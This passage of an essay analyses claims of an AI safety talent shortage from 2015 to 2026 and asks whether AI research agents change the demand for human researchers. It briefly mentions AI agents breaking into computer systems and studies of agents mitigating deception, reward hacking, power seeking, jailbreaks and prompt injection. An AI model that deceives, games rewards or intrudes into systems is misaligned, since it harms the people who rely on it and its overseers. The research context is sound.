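- machine-learning researchers who understood safety, above all those able to do work that defines the field
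- people able to run a small nonprofit or academic institute
- strategy researchers who could bring order to confused questions
- policy experts with the standing to get influential government jobs

80,000 Hours pointed out that the more specific the need, the fewer people can meet it, so a talent gap may mean that most people can't easily contribute. An employer that normally accepts 1 to 10 per cent of applicants will still reject at least 70 per cent if it becomes three times as willing to hire. By then, some posts that had been hard to fill two years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell which were best.

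The same article explains why an employer might not raise pay. Suppose ten people earn the same salary, and the employer has to offer 10 per cent more to attract an eleventh. If fairness requires raising everyone's pay, the new person costs 1.1 salaries plus ten raises of 0.1, or 2.1 salaries. The employer may sensibly leave the post empty, even though somebody would take it for 10 per cent more. This would be a real shortage at the going wage, and outsiders couldn't tell from the advertised salary how much it would cost to fill the post.

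A commenter on 80000_Hours' post of October 2018 wrote that organisations concerned with the long-term future would take almost everyone who could lead a research group, run operations or show real expertise, because such people need little supervision. But the commenter thought these organisations could never employ all the capable people who wanted junior posts, because their managers couldn't train dozens of people at once. This distinction later became the standard account. Another commenter concluded that the limit was organisations' capacity to use people, not the number of people available.

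These points reached a much wider audience in February 2019 through *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The anonymous author had applied for 20 positions without getting an offer and had spent the equivalent of seven or eight weeks of full-time work on the applications. Applying to one research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute took 50 hours. The author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers. The author also knew several other people with strong records who had failed at least five times. More than a hundred later forum posts and comments link to the account, some from 2026.

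This is good evidence that a strong academic record didn't guarantee a job, but it is little evidence about alignment research, because the positions were mostly in grantmaking, operations, research management and biosecurity, and none involved running experiments on AI systems. Many readers still took it as proof that the talent gap was a myth. Another applicant replied with a more successful record from 2018, which included places at an AI safety camp and on the same Oxford programme.

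That spring, 80,000 Hours added warnings to its older articles and advised readers not to base career decisions on the survey figures. It estimated that about 20 effective altruist organisations had 20 to 40 openings a year between them, fewer than one large consulting firm.

### Engineers wanted, 2021 and 2022

The next call for people came from a company and was far more precise. In November 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. He wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety organisations had told him the same. He promised that the main safety labs would be eager to interview anyone who could write a substantial contribution to a major machine-learning library.

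This claim of a shortage at the going wage came from an employer with open posts. It was also an advertisement, which Jones called a "long-form pitch for the role" in a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning. He didn't say how many vacancies Anthropic had or how long it had been looking.

When readers asked why engineers were scarce, Jones said that few engineers knew about the work, many had the wrong background (Anthropic needed experience with numerical and distributed systems more than with machine learning), and the company wanted only very good ones. A widely read essay could partly reduce the lack of information, but the high hiring standard was the employer's choice.

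Three years earlier, only 4 leaders in the 2018 survey had said their organisation would need more software developers, and only 2 had said the movement would. Jones attributed the change to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It led many safety researchers to study large models directly, which takes a lot of engineering. Different people answered in the two years, and Anthropic didn't exist in 2018, but this looks like a real change in what employers wanted.

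Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant, published *AI safety needs great product builders* a year later, on 2 November 2022. It extended Jones's argument to web developers, designers, product managers and founders, the people needed to make a software product like Ought's.

### The money disappears

Nine days later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy. Its founder's charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, had begun making grants early that year and quickly committed more than $100 million, some of it to AI safety. The fund's staff resigned the day before the filing and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Open Philanthropy, whose own assets had shrunk that year, paused most new funding commitments for work on long-term risks while it reconsidered its standards.

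People went from discussing how to spend money faster to discussing who would lose their salary. In August 2023, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to independent safety researchers, said the fund was unusually short of money.

The collapse raised the value of an extra dollar, the *m* in the survey ratio, without making good researchers any more common. Suppose a director would have asked for $3 million to lose a senior colleague. If the director now thought each extra dollar would do three times as much good, they would ask for only $1 million. By the definition in use since 2015, an organisation could therefore go from talent-constrained to funding-constrained in a week with the same staff, vacancies and applicants.

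The effect was also uneven. A lab funded by investors could keep hiring, while an independent researcher who had been promised a grant might have to look for another job.

In a later online discussion, after governments had begun to set up AI safety institutes, one participant said that it would make a huge difference to have ten times as many safety researchers of the caliber of the top twenty. Another replied that nobody can identify such people in advance, and that someone might need five or ten years of paid work to prove that good, while funders usually paid for one or two. On this view, the lack of outstanding researchers comes partly from a lack of money to try people out.

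The person who held this view said that the field would probably not change much if MATS suddenly took a thousand people in its next cohort, but would change dramatically if two of the main funders had ten times as much money. Another participant thought the money existed and that funders were slow to spend it.

Someone else objected to the word "constraint", which suggests a production line where only speeding up the slowest machine raises output. In AI safety, more money and more people would both produce more work, so saying the field lacks people can only mean that more people would add more than more money would. That difference may be small, because funders can move money between training and research until the last dollar does about as much good in each. Another participant answered that the same mathematics covers both cases. Economists give each limited resource a "shadow price",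 the extra output from one more unit of it, and several resources can have high shadow prices at once. That reply seems right, but anyone claiming a shortage still has to show that the difference is large, which neither side tried to do.

### Two answers in 2023

In September 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued that there should be more AI safety organisations. He said many capable people wanted to work on safety, and existing employers weren't growing fast enough to take them. He asked founders and funders to start new organisations, but admitted to being biased, since he had recently founded Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

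This was a claim of surplus at the going wage, or what Arrow and Capron called a shortage of demand. It and Jones's claim can both be true. Someone who had finished a fellowship and wanted to test a research idea might find no job, while Anthropic still had no engineer for its distributed systems.

OpenAI, meanwhile, was seeking people from outside the field. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team and set a goal of solving, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and said that machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment would be critical. In December it offered $10 million in grants to academics, nonprofits and individual researchers, without requiring experience in alignment.

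OpenAI based its appeal mostly on need. It started with a problem and a deadline, and reasoned from these to the number of able people who ought to be working on it. The grants did create some paid work for them. But the team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power, a problem that more researchers would not have solved.

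### Narrower claims, 2024 to spring 2026

From 2024 on, people who described a shortage usually specified which kinds of people were lacking. Clay later cited Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, run with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, as evidence of demand for leadership, policy expertise and media skills. The survey's 25 respondents were attending a meeting of people who coordinate the effective altruism movement. Rethink Priorities also sent a shorter version to other organisations, but only seven people answered.

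MATS's interviews, meanwhile, shifted the emphasis from people who run experiments to senior researchers who need no supervision. If supervisors are scarce, founders should be too, because each new organisation needs someone to lead it. Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) that the field gives founders, and people who build programmes for others, less status than researchers and writers. He said this drives potential founders away and slows the growth of the organisations that could employ everyone else.

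The critic who thought MATS fellows had been getting worse agreed that the field needed more people able to lead, but doubted that a larger training programme would produce them. Big employers have the most money and the best-known jobs, and they want staff who can carry out other people's plans. A programme that measures its success by placements will therefore select people who fit that description. As it becomes a route to some of the best-paid jobs in the world, it will also attract people who care little about the dangers of AI.

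Someone at MATS replied that even most of the technical mentors whom the critic rated highly seemed to think people could learn strategic judgement on the job, and expected demand for managers to rise as organisations grew. The person at MATS knew of only two start-ups from the safety community that sold training data or practice tasks for AI models, but the critic was willing to bet on many more within two years, now that the business had become so profitable. If the critic is right, a campaign for founders could produce suppliers to the labs as well as employers of safety researchers.

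Neither gave a count of founders who had sought funding or of good proposals that lacked a founder. Kidd's claim is plausible given how MATS describes the supervision problem, but nobody seems to have tested it with data. The April 2026 claim by Topaz and colleagues that generalists are the scarcest group also seems untested.

In February 2026 a forum post, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why top candidates still struggled to find roles, as applicants had asked in 2019. The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board answered that impressive applicants often lack the skills and background knowledge a role requires. He added that a neglected problem may need more people even if existing organisations can't manage them.

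One reader wondered whether the field needed more jobs before it needed more appeals. The original poster asked why funders weren't paying for middle managers and training if management was the limit. He thought a field that believed it had five or ten years should be hiring as aggressively as technology companies did during the pandemic. His objection is a good one, although technology companies had many more managers to start with.

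### The general appeal returns

After AI agents broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026, organisations again made general appeals for more people to work on AI safety. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and 80,000 Hours all said publicly in 2026 that the field had too few people. Their statements combine a claim that too few people were available at the going wage for the posts they were trying to fill with a need-based claim that the danger requires more people than the field has.

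| Period | Main claim | Source | Sense of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Safety research has money but too few able people | 80,000 Hours | Talent-constrained, with a dynamic shortage to come |
| 2017–2018 | Good hires are worth far more than they cost | 80,000 Hours' surveys | Talent-constrained, partly need-based |
| 2018–2019 | A few skills are scarce, applicants are not | 80,000 Hours; *After one year of applying for EA jobs* | Going wage for rare skills, surplus elsewhere |
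| 2021–2022 | Safety labs lack excellent engineers | Jones | Going wage |
| 2022–2023 | Grants are scarce | Funders after FTX | Funding-constrained |
| 2023 | There are too few organisations | Hobbhahn | Shortage of demand |
| 2023 | Machine-learning experts should move into alignment | OpenAI | Need-based |
| 2024 to spring 2026 | Senior researchers, founders or generalists are scarce | MATS, Kidd, Topaz and colleagues | Going wage for particular roles |
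| Summer 2026 onwards | Safety work needs many more people | METR, UK institute, 80,000 Hours | Going wage and need-based |

### How much of the change was in the labour market?

The labour market for AI safety researchers has probably changed less than the table suggests. In late 2022, claims shifted from a shortage of people to a shortage of money within weeks, far too quickly for the supply of researchers to have changed. The claims of 2015 also followed a burst of new donations. When people define a shortage by comparing the value of another hire with the value of more funding, a change in the amount of funding will look like a change in the labour market.

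Claims of shortage have narrowed to senior people, but that isn't mainly because the market changed either. It seems more likely that the field slowly adopted a better description than that senior researchers suddenly ran short in 2025. The forum commenter of 2018 described almost the same market that MATS found in late 2025, though he was writing about all organisations concerned with the long-term future, not just those in AI safety.

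Two changes look real. Employers began to want engineers once safety research involved experiments on large models, and the number of beginners grew much faster than the number of places open to them. MATS's acceptance rate has fallen since 2022 even though the programme has grown a lot. People applying to several programmes at once can explain only part of that fall, so many more people must also want to enter the field.

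Differences between the speakers explain much of the remaining change. Anthropic was hiring engineers when Jones wrote that engineers were scarce, Ought built products and wanted product builders, and Hobbhahn had just founded an organisation when he called for more of them. A new claim may therefore reflect a new speaker. These claims could still be right, since people often start a project because they have seen a gap. Statements that were awkward for the speaker to make are more persuasive, such as 80,000 Hours' retreat from its own slogan in 2018.

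The incidents of 2026 drew attention to the latest appeals for more people, but they can't have caused the whole shortage, because 80,000 Hours was already making such appeals before the incidents. METR's complaint that it lacked people also came after new funding, as the claims of 2015 had.

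## Whether AI systems reduce the need for human researchers

People who claim there is a shortage have mostly assumed that humans do the research. By 2026 AI systems were doing part of it, which could raise or lower demand for researchers. When an AI system takes over a task, an employer needs fewer people for each project. But each researcher can then finish more projects, so another hire is worth more, and an employer with many unanswered questions may want a bigger team.

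### Which task holds up the others

In an invented example, a safety project takes 2 weeks of a senior researcher's time, to choose the question and check the results, and 8 weeks of a junior's time, to run the experiments. An organisation with 2 seniors can finish one project a week and keep 8 juniors busy. If it can't find more seniors, the number of juniors it needs depends on which tasks AI speeds up:

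| What AI speeds up | Senior weeks per project | Junior weeks per project | Projects per week | Juniors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Experiments, fourfold | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Choosing and checking, twofold | 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Faster experiments alone don't let the organisation finish more projects, because its seniors have no time to spare, and 6 of the 8 juniors now have nothing to do. But hiring another senior becomes more valuable. Suppose a project is worth $30,000 and a junior costs $2,000 a week. A third senior adds half a project a week, worth $15,000. Before experiments got faster, that senior would have needed 4 juniors, leaving $7,000 a week for the senior's own pay. Now the senior needs only 1 junior, leaving $13,000. Tools that speed up experiments can therefore worsen a shortage of seniors and add to a surplus of juniors.

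Similarly, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint. Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process leaves the whole limited by the slowest remaining part. AI users surveyed by METR (2026) also reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, and METR suspects that even those figures are too high.

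### Agents on problems with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do one kind of alignment research: finding ways to train a known fault out of a model. Of the ten faults it covered, four concern honesty: giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), stating known falsehoods under pressure (deception), making claims a source doesn't support (hallucination) and concealing uncertainty. Two concern attacks: complying with harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards (jailbreaks) and obeying instructions hidden in documents or other data (prompt injection). The other four are power seeking, exploiting loopholes in a goal (reward hacking), social bias and privacy violations.

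For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a method and wrote it up. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, and all five agents could see the result before their next attempts. The rules barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and disqualified any method that significantly harmed the small model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

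A method's score was the share of the gap between baseline and perfect performance that it closed, (*score* − *baseline*)/(1 − *baseline*). Going from 40 to 70 per cent on a benchmark, for example, closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

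Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten faults. They were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. API fees were about $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for that long would have cost roughly $130, not counting the GPUs.

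Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed. The researchers had one attempt at each idea, or about four per fault, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck, so the agents' figure is probably somewhat inflated.

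Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead look larger than it was. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. It also reports that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, which implies that the best researcher closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent. The comparison with the best researcher is more useful because employers try to hire the best applicant.

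Another result gives some reason to doubt that research taste will stay scarce. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea as the starting point and 30 times without one, and the two sets did about equally well. On these problems, the agents apparently didn't need an experienced person to tell them where to begin. But they depended on what people had already published. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on a single known technique.

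People had also chosen the faults and validated the benchmarks. The validation mattered because agents that worked towards only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalise. If researchers have no good test for a fault, such agents have no score to improve. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification.

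In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced training data that raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72 per cent. The trial was much closer to a lab engineer's daily work than the experiments on small models were. But the audit covers only those ten faults, and Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit.

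### Agents on open questions

Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse on research that had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running that model the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one question per agent. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in API credit and GPU time. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

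The agents did all the engineering, including debugging their GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the experiments were badly motivated and the writing was almost unreadable, although each found a few minor results interesting.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to poor judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small, weak tests, and both spent less than half their API budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

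Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI system had written the papers. But the scores were far from borderline, and repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

The agents also worked without human research guidance. A senior researcher who met with an agent for half an hour a day might well have stopped it from dropping a good idea after one weak test. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, although it is closer to how an employer would use an agent. Their results show that these agents can't yet replace the person who directs a project, but they don't show how many projects one person could direct using them.

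### Claude's share of research at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous). At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that none of the work was fully autonomous.

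Anthropic's models made the ratings, using records such as Slack messages. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports that Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and compared Claude's ratings with those of staff. The ratings matched exactly 59 per cent of the time and were within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two members of staff rating the same task matched only 35 per cent of the time, so Claude may be at least as good a judge as a colleague. But work that Claude leads is only one level away from work on which it collaborates, so the 26 per cent could be quite inaccurate, and the rise since February is more convincing than the exact figure.

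Work records are probably better evidence of how much AI helps staff than the staff's own estimates. METR (2026) judged the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

The measure covers all of Anthropic's research and development, most of which isn't safety work. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and 12 per cent of the portion for AI-driven research, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Those shares are conservative, because Anthropic classed work as capabilities research when it helped safety and capabilities equally. Agents were evidently doing some safety research, but the figures don't measure how much of it they led.

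Tasks that Claude leads still need a supervisor, so Claude leading 26 per cent of the work doesn't mean that 26 per cent fewer researchers are needed. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. According to Globaia, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speedup to AI, mainly from helping human researchers rather than working autonomously. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

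Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and in November it was still moving staff into alignment and security. At least in the short run, the agents did not remove its need for people in those areas.

### What employers expect of newcomers

The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior people who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They expected to put more weight on research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems. They said senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and someone else later had to rewrite.

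The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and this forecast has held up fairly well. It fits what Kirgis and colleagues found two years later. It fits the experiment by Chen and colleagues less well, because the agents there found good methods without a person's direction. Which parts of research AI can do seems to depend heavily on whether the work has a clear score.

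The MATS forecast covers late 2027 to late 2030, so hiring in 2026 is only an early test of it. The June 2026 snapshot of safety jobs contains few early-career posts. That resembles the predicted decline, but a single day's count can't show a trend, and a lack of supervisors could explain the low number just as well. Repeating the count each year would be a better test, because it would show whether junior research posts decline faster than junior posts in operations or policy, where agents that run experiments matter less.

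Running standard experiments on other people's ideas looks like the riskiest skill for someone entering the field to rely on. An agent running all year at $4 an hour would cost about $35,000 in API fees, compared with roughly $200,000 for a year at the rate Anthropic pays its fellows. Building a benchmark that captures a new fault, or noticing that an agent has abandoned an idea too soon, looks safer for now. Chen was an Anthropic fellow when he worked on the automated researchers, so newcomers can do this sort of work.

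Judgement may become harder to acquire if people normally learn it by running experiments under a senior colleague, because supervising agents takes up some of that colleague's time. In the hypothetical field of 100 seniors, if each gave two-thirds of their supervising time to agents and took 1 junior instead of 3, the number of seniors would grow by 26 per cent a year instead of 59. But a newcomer can now try out an idea that would once have needed a small team. Each of the Kirgis projects had an API budget of $3,000, well below the $8,000 a month that MATS offers a fellow for computing.

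### More output, and more to check

Some researchers say they are building these agents because there are too few people to do the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that progress on alignment was "bottlenecked by human researchers", and that promising directions far outnumbered the people available to pursue them. They are claiming a need-based shortage. If they are right, agents will mostly take on questions that nobody was working on, and few researchers will lose work to them.

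Agents also make it harder to express the need for researchers as a headcount. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If that happened in safety research, a target of several thousand researchers would be of little use, because a field of 1,100 might produce far more than people expected when they set the target.

But the 100 people would have to judge work that once took 10,000. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no clear test of success, and that its results can look convincing while containing serious errors that both people and agents miss. They expect this problem even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. A lab could then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe. Hiring more people to check the results would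 help only if they could find errors that current researchers miss, and many people who can run experiments may not be able to do that.
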